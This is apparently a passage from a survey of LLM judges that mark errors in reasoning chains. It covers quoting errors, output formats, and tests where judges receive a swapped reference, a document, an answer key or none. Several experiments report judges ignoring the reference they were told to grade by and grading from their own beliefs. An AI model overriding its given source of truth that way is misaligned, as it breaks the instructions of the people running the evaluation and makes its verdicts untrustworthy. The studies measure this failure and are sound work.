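A judge of reasoning has to copy incorrect text exactly, but language models tend to correct text as they copy it. Semin and colleagues mention repaired typos, changed capital letters and corrected false statements. In the jar chain, a judge might correctly identify the 6 as a mistake but quote the line as "12 crates with 8 jars each". The correct finding is then lost because a search for the quote finds no match in the chain.

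When a judge corrects an error while quoting it, the problem is worse if the chain later corrects itself, because the quotation would then match the corrected line and the program would highlight that line instead of the error. In a tagged copy, a judge could write the corrected "12 × 8 = 96" with no tag, and the error would go unnoticed unless a program compared the copy with the original.

A single wrong letter can keep a judge's quote from matching the answer. In an example from *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025), a model asked about the Olympic champion Petra van Staveren wrote "Petra van Stoveren". If a judge quotes the name with its usual spelling, the quote doesn't appear in the answer.

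Evidence that models repair errors in reasoning comes mostly from related tasks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe students' calculus work, and it sometimes corrected their mistakes. After they told it not to, it still did so in under 2% of samples. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), a similar instruction reduced the rewriting of misspelled and scrambled words by roughly 30% to 50% in two small models, but slightly increased errors on clean text. Both studies used images, where a model has to guess at unclear writing, so models may copy more accurately from text.

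*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into formal mathematics and back into words. The system sometimes fixed small slips, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product, and students found their mistakes by noticing that the restated step differed from their own. A judge's program could similarly treat any difference between the judge's copy of the text and the original as a place to check.

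Models also fail to copy text reliably even when it contains no errors to fix. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) told models to quote evidence word for word for 186 Czech and Slovak claims. Mixtral 8x7B did worst, giving invalid output for 61.8% of them. Newer models still make mistakes on long passages. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked for whole contract clauses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 56% exactly. The typical errors were a plausible wrong token in the middle and copying past the end. But the task also involved choosing the right clause and putting it into JSON, and fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from 16% to 96%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in learning what the task required.

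Repetition makes copying harder. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made mistakes on repetitive strings, and that accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. Wen, Zhang and colleagues think that models copy by finding a similar stretch of text and writing what came next, so when a stretch is repeated, a model can continue from the wrong occurrence. A trace that works through the same equation several times is also repetitive, though much less so than a string of zeros and ones.

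None of these studies measured how often a judge corrects an error while quoting it. Until someone does, short quotations and a check that each one occurs in the chain are sensible precautions. LogitMatch would prevent such corrections, but a judge blocked from writing "8" might quote a different passage instead.

### The cost of each format

Semin and colleagues give formulas for the length of the judge's answer in characters, where *n* is the length of the text, *m* the number of spans and *l* their average length:

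- Tagging: *n* + 28*m*
- Indexing: 17*m*
- Matching: 13 + *m*(29 + *l*)

For a trace of 10,000 tokens with five errors of 20 tokens each, *n* is 40,000 and *l* is 80, at about four characters per token. Tagging takes 40,140 characters, or about 10,000 tokens. Matching takes 558 characters, or about 140 tokens, and indexing takes 85 characters, or about 21 tokens. Tagging therefore takes roughly 70 times as many tokens as matching, though the matching and indexing estimates are somewhat low because brackets and digits use more tokens per character than prose does. Numbered input keeps the answer short but adds a number to each of some 7,500 words, which more than doubles the text the judge reads.

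The relative gap in token use narrows when the judge reasons first, because reasoning adds the same number of tokens to every format. If the judge spends 5,000 tokens on reasoning, tagging takes about 15,000 tokens in total and matching about 5,100. Štulc and Drchal saw the same effect on legal passages, where reasoning reduced the ratio of tokens used by tagging to those used by quoting from 3.6 to 1.3.

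Quoting spans with an occurrence number seems better for long chains with few errors. Tagging makes more sense for short chains or chains with errors in almost every line.

### Mapping findings back to the text

Some judges don't report spans directly. They list false claims or write a corrected version, and a later step works out which words were at fault. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, compared three such pipelines in Mu-SHROOM, a contest on marking hallucinations in factual answers. These are their English test results with context from a web search on the question:

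| What the judge does | How the spans are found | Judge model | Intersection-over-union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies out unsupported text | Exact substring match | GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 |
| Checks separate facts against a knowledge graph | A model maps each false fact to words in the answer | GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 |
| Corrects the answer with as few changes as possible | Edit distance: a program marks deleted and replaced words | o1 | 0.53 |

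Each mapping method used a different way of detecting errors, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the mapping. But when Huang and colleagues read through the outputs, they found that the knowledge graph identified false facts reasonably well, while mapping those facts to spans was "extremely unreliable". When a judge restates a claim in its own words, much of the information about where the claim appeared is lost.

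The edit-distance method makes use of the judge's habit of correcting text. If the judge changes "6 jars each" to "8 jars each", the program marks only the "6". The method works less well on a chain of thought, where one correction requires others. A consistent version of the jar chain would read "12 × 8 = 96", "10 a day for 5 days = 50" and "96 − 50 = 46". The program would mark eight numbers in a chain with three errors, because it cannot distinguish a value carried over from an earlier error from a new mistake. The program also ignores words that the judge adds, so it does not mark pure omissions.

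In the same contest, Creo and colleagues flagged words to which a set of specialized language models assigned low probability, then had Llama-3.1-8B propose a span around each one. Their English score was 0.30, about the same as they report for marking every word as hallucinated, though their confidence scores gave some indication of which words the annotators had marked.

### Tags with a probability

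An ordinary tag does not distinguish a blatant error from a doubtful one. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, September 2026) describes judges whose tags also carry a probability. These judges were built for SHROOM-Visions, the contest on image descriptions, so they did not read reasoning traces either. Each tag gives the type of error and one of three levels, which correspond to one, two or all three human annotators agreeing that the span is hallucinated. The prompt requires the judge to return the text character for character without fixing typos, to mark the smallest piece of text that contains the error, and to give a doubtful span the lowest level instead of leaving it unmarked.

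Five judges worked independently, four of them fine-tuned on human labels and one prompted with six examples. A program then averaged the five probabilities for each character. If only two judges marked the "6" in the jar chain, one at 0.67 and the other at 0.33, the "6" would get (0.67 + 0.33) / 5 = 0.20.

Keeping the characters that at least two of the five judges marked gave an average intersection-over-union of 0.49 across four languages, and the system ranked first in three of them on correlation with the annotators. Requiring three votes lowered the overlap to 0.46. The two-vote rule probably did better because the annotators seldom agreed, with 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters marked by only one of the three. Characters marked by more judges also tended to be marked by more annotators. On average, 0.11 annotators marked a character that no judge marked, and 2.07 marked a character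 that all five judges marked.

Huang and colleagues also combined five systems by voting. This raised the correlation with annotators by about 5% on average, but reduced the overlap between the marked spans and the annotators' spans by about as much.

The accuracy of a single judge's probabilities depended heavily on training. For invented content, the fine-tuned Gemma-4 judge in Ehsan and colleagues' committee was off by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Gemma-4 judge given only a prompt and examples was off by 0.50, and the committee as a whole by 0.31. Someone who can only prompt judges would probably do better to count votes from several than to ask one for a probability.

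## Experiments on whether the judge obeys its source of truth

A prompt can name one text as the judge's only source of truth. To test whether the judge complies, researchers create conflicts between that text and what the judge learned in training, because compliance is visible only when the two disagree.

### The swapped-reference experiment

In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, did this for judges of short factual answers. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and has to grade the candidate by the reference. For each question, the researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and had a model write a candidate to match each version. That gives four pairings, shown here for the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup:

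| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Buffon (original) | Gianluigi Buffon | Correct |
| Gianluigi Buffon (original) | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II (swapped) | Gianluigi Buffon | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II (swapped) | Joyce John II | Correct |

Joyce John II is not a footballer, but that should not affect a judge that grades by the reference. The accuracy gap is the judge's accuracy on the first two pairings minus its accuracy on the last two. A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero.

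The questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open (search-engine queries), PopQA (people, places and works of varying fame), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts sorted by how fast they change). A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, while a plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5. For a question about a goalkeeper, the random swap was Joyce John II and the plausible swap was the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

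Lee and colleagues tested three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models as judges. The table shows results, in percent, for seven of these thirteen judges on SciQ with random swaps. Its last two columns split the swapped-reference score into its two pairings.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Accepts the matching answer | Rejects the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
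| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

*The split figures for the larger thinking model average 84.5, slightly below its reported total.*

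With a swapped reference, GPT-4o rejected about 86% of candidates, whether they gave the original answer, which was true but did not match the reference, or the swapped answer, which matched but was false. Its accuracy was therefore near 50%, though it wasn't guessing. Lee and colleagues describe the judges as disregarding the reference, but a judge that did so would have accepted the original answer. GPT-4o behaved more as if an answer had to be true and also match the reference. Llama-3.3-70B fits the description better, since it accepted the original answer 58% of the time.

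The small thinking model made the opposite error, accepting 76% of the original answers even though they contradicted the swapped reference. It also accepted nearly every answer that matched that reference. When judging reasoning, a model with this error would miss steps that replace the document's value with the true one, whereas a model with the earlier error would flag steps that correctly follow a document it takes to be wrong.

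Size alone did not help. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 57.6 points on the same test and its 7B version lost 42.3.

### The judge's own knowledge as the cause

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judge's own knowledge was responsible for the gap. They asked each judge the questions without a reference and selected those where its answer differed from the dataset's. GPT-4o gave a different answer on 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions. When they used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference, the gap almost disappeared. The judges could therefore grade by a replaced reference as long as they agreed with it.

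This evidence is good but less clear than it appears. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge. If any contradiction could cause the failure, accuracy with the original reference should have fallen, producing a gap in the opposite direction. That didn't happen, probably because a model's beliefs are weak on questions it gets wrong. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For the separation of church and state, for example, the dataset has "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

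Two other results suggest that the strength of the belief matters. Replacing people's names with very famous ones produced a larger gap for every judge than replacing them with obscure ones. A model has learned enough about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a World Cup goalkeeper, but may have learned nothing about Izumi Iimura. On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones.

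Judges also seem less likely to follow a reference when it is absurd. Lee and colleagues kept only plausible swaps that all thirteen judges considered wrong, so both plausible and random swaps contradicted the judges' knowledge. Yet GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 22.0 points with plausible swaps and 48.7 with random ones. A judge may treat an absurd reference as a data error. Real documents are seldom that absurd, so the results with plausible swaps probably better reflect how judges behave in practice.

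### Prompts that ask for obedience

The standard prompt in these tests tells the judge to compare the candidate with the reference, but not what to do if the reference looks wrong. Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives with GPT-4o. The accuracy gaps, in points, were:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Explicit instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
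| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| Reasoning first, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The explicit instruction tells the judge that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and that it should grade "based ONLY on the given gold target". This is the closest equivalent to the "only source of truth" wording in the context judge's prompt. It was the only change that narrowed the gap on all four datasets with both kinds of swap, but more than two thirds of the gap remained on SciQ's random swaps. The worked examples, which included the Joyce John II case with the right verdict, made little difference.

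Asking the judge to reason improved its performance on plausible swaps but made it much worse on random swaps in SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a right verdict on a random swap to a wrong one, and in all of them the judge overrode the reference. In one case, the reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o labeled the reference incorrect in its reasoning, gave Shere Khan as the answer, and marked the candidate wrong even though it matched the reference.

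Reasoning hurt GPT-4o, while the larger thinking model and GPT-5 did very well. This may be because the prompt limited GPT-4o to five bullet points and because GPT-4o, unlike the other two, had no special training in long reasoning. A builder who can choose the judge will probably gain more from a newer reasoning model than from rewording the prompt for an old one.

### From short answers to documents

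A judge of reasoning usually reads a passage or an article as its source, which may not mention a step that the judge has learned is true. Such a step should be labeled "unsupported". *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation by deleting evidence. A model checks a claim against a set of sentences and cites the ones that support its verdict. A program then removes those sentences and the model checks the claim again, for four rounds. Without the evidence, the verdict should change to "not enough information".

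On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth, so it still gave some of the same verdicts without the evidence it had cited. Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% and 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and 2%. The first figure in each pair overstates the problem because a document can support a claim in several places, but this affects the second figure less. On claims from scientific papers, GPT-4o-mini kept 1% after the fourth deletion, perhaps because it had memorized fewer of them.

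Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse. After training on claims with their evidence, Llama-3.1-8B was right 96% of the time but kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. Deng and colleagues then added training examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the right answer. Initial accuracy stayed at 96%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished the two versions, but the new version kept only 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion.

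*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that models were more likely to classify a statement as following from a premise if they classified the statement itself as true, even when the premise was random.

The problem also persists in newer models. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told six models to ignore their own beliefs and answer questions only from a passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with them. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the pattern. But the conflict had little effect when the task was only to copy out the sentence containing the answer.

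GPT-5's small gap in the swapped-reference test is therefore weak evidence that recent judges will obey a long document, because matching two short answers is closer to copying than to reading. The copying result also suggests that, as a precaution, the judge should quote the relevant part of the document before giving a verdict.

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) counted it as a success when a fact-checking model resisted a false document. In cases where the model had been consistently right without any document, GPT-4o-mini resisted 40% of the time and DeepSeek-v3 72%. For a judge that should follow the document, those would be failure rates. GPT-4o-mini often gave in to false evidence but often kept its verdict when evidence was missing, so a judge like it may handle contradicted steps better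 than unsupported ones.

### Judges of 2026

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered one fact in each source passage, for instance changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages, and the same models then checked those answers against the original passages. They flagged an error in 84.6% of their verdicts on answers that followed the altered fact. This shows that the models can catch contradictions, but not that they obey the source, because the original passage and the judge's own knowledge would normally agree. Giving the judges the altered passages instead would test whether they obey the source.

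In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (September 2026), Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues did use false sources. They had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists held true facts about Czech and Slovak topics, some had invented names, and some were counterfactual, with real names and dates in the wrong places. A judge then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences followed the list. Kimi K3 rated the counterfactual texts 0.05 points lower than the factual ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging the same texts, rated them 0.18 points lower.

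The writing models might really have done worse on strange input, so the researchers compared Kimi's scores with human ratings of 648 texts. Kimi's scores were higher than the humans' by 0.35 points on factual lists, 0.25 on fictional ones and 0.16 on counterfactual ones. Its leniency therefore depended on whether the source was true, but only by about a fifth of a point.

Telling the judge which kind of list it was reading did not help. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.15, and its weighted kappa with the humans fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Kimi's scores barely changed.

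These effects may be small partly because the texts used obscure local facts. When asked to classify the texts, Kimi labelled 44% of the factual ones as counterfactual, and DeepSeek labelled 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual. The source therefore contradicted little that either model had reliably learned, and well-known facts could produce a larger bias.

None of these experiments swapped the reference document given to a judge that marks spans in a chain of thought. The four pairings would be easy to adapt to such a judge, with an edited passage as the reference and a chain of thought as the candidate.

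### When obedience matters most

Judges may rarely disregard an ordinary source outright. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a hand check of 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer based on its own knowledge, though that answer fit a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question.

Obeying the source of truth matters more when a benchmark counts outside knowledge as an error. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning steps labelled against documents, does this. A judge would be wrong to pass a step that brings in outside knowledge, even if the step is true, but the context judge's exemption for world knowledge would often allow it.

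Fictional sources are a risk because a story or puzzle may deliberately contradict stable, well-known facts, and judges deferred to the source least on such facts. Outdated documents cause a similar conflict. If the task is to report the population given in an old census, a chain that gives the current population is wrong.

The judge has seldom seen private records in training, so it has little prior knowledge that could conflict with them. It may instead fill gaps in the records with what is usual, for example by accepting a 30-day return period that the shop's policy never mentions.

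Revised sources may be the hardest case. If a medical guideline changes after the judge's training, the judge may flag a chain that follows the new version and pass one that repeats the old. The FreshQA result offers limited reassurance because it concerns facts known to change often, whereas a rule that stood for decades before its revision would look like a stable fact to the judge.

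## Experiments on showing the judge a document, the correct answer or neither

Even a judge that follows its source of truth can check only what that source covers. A reference document lets the judge compare each claim with a text, but documents rarely include the arithmetic and inferences that a chain adds. A ground-truth answer shows whether the chain's final answer is correct, but not where the chain went wrong or whether it reached the correct answer by luck. A blind judge, which sees neither, works on any text, but it can catch only errors that conflict with its own knowledge or with the rest of the chain.

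### Two errors that cancel

In the jar problem, a shop has 12 crates of 8 jars, sells 10 jars each weekday, and has 46 left after a full week. This altered chain also ends at 46:

1. "12 × 8 = 116"
2. "10 a day for 7 days = 70"
3. "116 − 70 = 46"

The product should be 96, and the shop sells on only five days. The false product adds 20 jars and the two extra days remove 20, so the errors cancel. What a judge makes of the chain depends on what else it sees:

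| Shown with the chain | What the judge can establish | What it would probably report |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with instructions to check only against it | "7 days" conflicts with "each weekday" | Line 2 |
| The answer, 46 | The final number is right | Nothing, unless it checks the product anyway |
| Nothing | 12 × 8 is 96 | Line 1, and a wrong final answer |
| The question and the answer | Both errors, and that the final number is right | Depends on how much weight it gives the match |

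The blind judge correctly finds the error in the product. After fixing it, the judge gets 96 − 70 = 26 and wrongly concludes that 46 is incorrect, because it has no information about the weekends.

The limit in the first row comes partly from the instructions. The question contains all the numbers, so a judge also told to check the arithmetic could find both errors without seeing the answer. A known answer helps most on harder problems, where checking every inference can be as difficult as solving the problem.

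The last row describes Nguyen and colleagues' maths judge. Under its ground-truth rule, the judge has to doubt two correct findings on this chain because the final answer is right. It would probably still flag the false product, which leaves no room for interpretation. It is more likely to drop the finding about the seven days, because it could pass that step by assuming that the shop sells every day.

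### Flagged chains and wrong answers

Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge in 2025 and counted a chain as hallucinated if the judge marked at least one span. The maths judge read chains for r-GSM and GSM-Symbolic, which contain altered grade-school word problems, and for Seven Objects, which contains ordering puzzles. The context judge, which does not see the correct answer, read chains for SpartQA, which describes the positions of shapes, and for Break, which asks about short passages. The table sets the flagged share of ordinary chains of thought beside the share of wrong answers, in percent:

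| Benchmark | Judge sees the answer | Chains flagged | Wrong answers, Gemini-1.5-Pro | Wrong answers, Gemini-1.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-GSM | Yes | 12.0 | 21.8 | 14.1 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Yes | 14.5 | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| Seven Objects | Yes | 21.5 | 14.0 | 25.2 |
| SpartQA | No | 80.0 | 38.1 | 52.7 |
| Break | No | 14.5 | 13.6 | 16.4 |

The table has two columns of wrong answers because it is unclear which model wrote the chains. The paper's text names Gemini-1.5-Flash, but the five accuracies listed alongside the flagged rates are identical to Gemini-1.5-Pro's in the paper's main results, and the captions of two example chains also name Pro.

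The r-GSM figures are hard to reconcile if the chains are Pro's. Under the ground-truth rule, the judge should flag every chain with a wrong answer, so it should have flagged at least 21.8%, which is more than it did. Sampling alone doesn't explain the gap. Pro's accuracy fits 172 right answers out of 220, which leaves 48 wrong. The flagged rates are all whole or half percentages, which suggests 200 judged chains per benchmark. Even if the 20 missing chains all had wrong answers, 28 wrong ones would remain, or 14% of 200, still more than the judge flagged. Either the judge passed some chains with wrong answers despite being shown the correct ones, or the judged chains came from another run or another model. If they were Flash's, the gap would be only two points, which could be due to chance.

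On GSM-Symbolic, where the judge was given the correct answers, Pro's figures nearly match the flagged rate. The figures for Break match almost as well, though the judge was not given the answers there. The close match on GSM-Symbolic therefore doesn't establish that the judge flagged chains because their answers were wrong. Only a chain-by-chain comparison could show how much the judge relied on the answer.

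SpartQA is the most puzzling case. If the rates and accuracies describe the same chains, the judge flagged correctly answered chains amounting to at least 42% of all chains, or at least 27% if Flash wrote them. Luck explains part of this, because the questions have four options and a faulty chain can still reach the right answer by chance. If all the flagged chains were faulty and a quarter of them did so, that would account for 20 percentage points. The rest would have to be false alarms or chains with flaws that did not affect the answer.

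The "missing context" label could easily produce false alarms. A SpartQA question may list a dozen relations between shapes in three blocks, and a good chain uses only a few of them. The judge must decide which unused facts were crucial, without a correct answer to suggest that the chain had used enough. Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's spans with human labels, so the 80% could reflect how the chains reason or how the judge labels them.

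Tagging key facts from the question, the paper's main method, lowered the flagged share from 12.0% to 6.0% on r-GSM, from 21.5% to 12.5% on Seven Objects and from 80.0% to 74.0% on SpartQA. It made almost no difference on Break and none on GSM-Symbolic. When the judge is shown the correct answer, these reductions depend partly on accuracy, because a model that gets more answers right produces fewer chains in which the judge must find an error.

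On Seven Objects, the flagged share fell by 9 points while the reported accuracy rose by only 2.8. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations occur in intermediate steps and do not change the final answer. That is plausible, but the judge had instructions to doubt this kind of error.

### How much a correct answer proves

The scepticism in the ground-truth rule makes sense only if a correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition mathematics in *Right Is Not Enough*. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the preliminary contest of the Chinese olympiad, and the OpenMathReasoning training dataset. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then checked the reasoning against official solutions, and different annotators reviewed each label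 over three rounds.

For the 146 problems with a final answer, the paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 58 | 59 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 29 |

All 29 wrong answers came with flawed reasoning, as the ground-truth rule assumes. But the reasoning was also flawed in 50% of the chains with correct answers, compared with 60% of all chains. A judge that passed every chain with a correct answer would have missed 59 of the 88 flawed chains. The models also gave 13 correct answers to International Olympiad problems, and the annotators rejected the reasoning behind every one.

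These annotators applied a strict standard, counting a solution as flawed if it guessed the general result from a few examples, even if each statement in it was true. A judge that looks for contradictions and false calculations would find no span to mark in such a solution. The annotators also knew whether each answer had passed an initial check, so the zero in the table may partly reflect the same expectation that the rule gives a judge. In a simple word problem with a numerical answer, a wrong method is less likely to produce the right number, so a match there is stronger evidence.

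The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions in the OpenMathReasoning sample, but its results give 57.7% as the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning. That would make the flawed share of those answers 42.3%.

Guo and colleagues also built a judge, ParaStepVerifier, that works without the reference answer. It checks each step of a solution in a separate call. The judge sees the problem and the whole solution each time, but must decide only whether the step under review follows from the problem and the earlier steps. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, ParaStepVerifier identified flawed solutions with an F1 of 83.4 out of 100, compared with 75.9 for an ordinary judge.

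The ordinary judge's score is less impressive than it looks, because most of these 146 solutions are flawed and calling all of them flawed would give an F1 of 75.2. This comparison is rough, since the dataset also contains proofs. Still, the improvement suggests that a judge can have some success on hard problems without an answer key if it checks one step at a time.

### Showing or hiding the chain's own conclusion

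ParaStepVerifier's judge sees the later steps, which normally include the chain's final answer. That answer can therefore influence a judge even if the judge isn't given the correct one. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the final choice from the text. The benchmark contains 600 visual puzzles, mostly from China's civil service examination, each with a solution written out by people.

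Bi and colleagues tested three judge models on the responses of OpenAI's o1 to 40 of the puzzles, only six of which o1 had solved. The judges compared o1's reasoning with the human reasoning and scored the agreement out of 10. In one condition they also saw o1's final choice and the correct answer, and in the other they saw only the reasoning. As a control, the judges compared the human reasoning with an expanded version of itself.

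| Judge | o1 and human reasoning, choice shown | Same, choice hidden | Human reasoning and its expansion, choice shown | Same, choice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 7.80 | 6.35 | 8.70 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 7.65 | 6.60 | 8.80 | 8.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.95 | 8.20 | 9.25 | 9.85 |

The smaller DeepSeek judge raised o1's average score by 1.45 points when it was shown the final choices, although 34 of the 40 were wrong and should have lowered the scores. Bi and colleagues suspect that a final choice makes the reasoning look complete, and they describe the effect as a general tendency of language-model judges.

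Their results don't support so general a claim. With the choice shown, the DeepSeek judges gave higher scores in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other, but Llama gave lower scores in all five of its comparisons. Llama's scores fell more for the human reasoning, which led to the correct choice, than for o1's, so it was not penalizing wrong answers. Whether the scores rose or fell depended on the judge and had little to do with the choice being right.

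Bi and colleagues' further claim, that the scores are far too generous for a model that failed most of the puzzles, is less certain. They report that models sometimes reason correctly but answer wrongly, and a similarity score of 7 might be fair for a chain that identifies most of a visual pattern and then picks the wrong option.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about judges that mark spans, because its judges rated the similarity of two texts instead. Zollicoffer and Vu's two edits, inserting the correct final answer and deleting the steps that state one, would be easy to test with a span judge. If a judge marked "12 × 8 = 116" in the altered jar chain only after the last line was deleted, the conclusion must have kept the judge from marking the error.

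To test the ground-truth rule, researchers could give the judge the altered jar chain with the correct answer key, 46, with a false key such as 26, and with no key. They could also give it a flawless chain with a false key to measure how often the instruction to find an error makes the judge invent one. None of these studies gave one judge the same chains with a document, with an answer key and with neither, and then compared the spans it marked with human labels.

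### Telling the judge only that the answer is wrong

Researchers can tell a judge that a chain failed without giving it the correct answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used such a judge to train models in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. When a model fails a problem, it receives its own reasoning as a numbered list and is told that its final answer is incorrect and that at least one step must therefore contain an error. Without solving the problem again, it has to name the step where the reasoning first went wrong, not the step where the failure became visible. It then makes several new attempts from just before that step and learns from which of them succeed.

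Samanta and colleagues checked the choices of one trained model, OLMo-3-7B, on programming problems, where its chains averaged about 17 steps. They compared its choices with the first faulty step that Claude Opus 4.5 identified in each chain, so the standard was another judge's answer rather than a human label. About half of OLMo's choices fell at or before that step, and the rest came too late.

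That half is not an accuracy rate, because a model that always named step 1 would never be too late but would also locate nothing. OLMo's choices clustered in the early and middle parts of the chains, which suggests that it was doing more than always picking an early step.

The new attempts are a better check because they test whether the location was useful. At least one of four attempts succeeded 28.7% of the time when the retained steps came before the error that Opus had identified, compared with 16.3% when they included the error. Some of this difference may arise because errors that are easy to locate are also easy to fix. But training from self-chosen steps also beat training from random steps on at least six of ten benchmarks for each of two models, so the choices carried some information about where the reasoning failed.

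The prompt always included the hint that the answer was wrong, so the results do not show how much the hint helped. The hint rules out "no error" as a response, so the judge does not have to decide whether to mark anything. The experiment therefore cannot measure false alarms on sound chains. The method also requires someone to first find that the answer is wrong, by checking it or running tests on the program, so it would never examine the altered jar chain.

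### Judging without the answer

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well models could judge an answer from the question alone. They collected 500 responses to GSM-Symbolic and to DROP, the reading benchmark that includes Break. Half had correct final answers. The judges had to say whether each answer was correct, so this was a test of verdicts, not of spans. They had the question as a reference document and were not fully blind, but had to work out the answer themselves. These are four of the results for untagged responses, in percent:

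| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 63.9 | 64.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 88.8 | 47.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 accepted most of the correct answers but also more than half of the wrong ones. If it judged 1,000 responses, 150 of them wrong (a typical share for these benchmarks), it would reject 66 of the wrong answers and 85 of the correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. Simply comparing the responses with an answer key would find all 150 wrong answers.

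These judges all date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would almost certainly do much better on grade-school arithmetic. The weakness should reappear on problems too hard for the judge to solve reliably.

Adding the fact tags to the responses did not reliably make the judges more accurate. With tags, Llama-3.2-90B rejected 59.6% of the wrong answers, up from 47.2%, but both GPT-4o models that Nguyen and colleagues tested rejected fewer. On average across the six judges, accuracy fell slightly for both correct and wrong answers.

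In a related test, a newer judge, Gemini-3-Flash, gave each tag low, medium or high confidence, depending on whether the tagged fact mattered to the question and whether the response had matched it to the right phrase. The judge gave low confidence to 13.8% of tags in responses with wrong answers and 6.0% of tags in responses with correct answers. Even in responses with wrong answers, it gave high confidence to 73.0% of tags. Many of those responses had probably picked out the right facts and then used them incorrectly, which a comparison with the question does not reveal.

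Without a document or the correct answer, a judge can check a response against the model's other responses to the same question. SelfCheckGPT, which Nguyen and colleagues used alongside their span judges, samples several responses from the model. A judge, here GPT-4o, then checks whether the other responses support each sentence of the first one. The method assumes that facts the model has learned will recur across its responses and that made-up claims will vary.

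SelfCheckGPT and the span judges ranked the benchmarks differently. SelfCheckGPT gave Gemini-1.5-Flash's ordinary chains a hallucination score of 44.6 out of 100 on GSM-Symbolic and 17.3 on SpartQA, while the span judges flagged 14.5% of chains on GSM-Symbolic and 80.0% on SpartQA. The two methods measure different things, so their rankings can be compared but the sizes of their numbers cannot.

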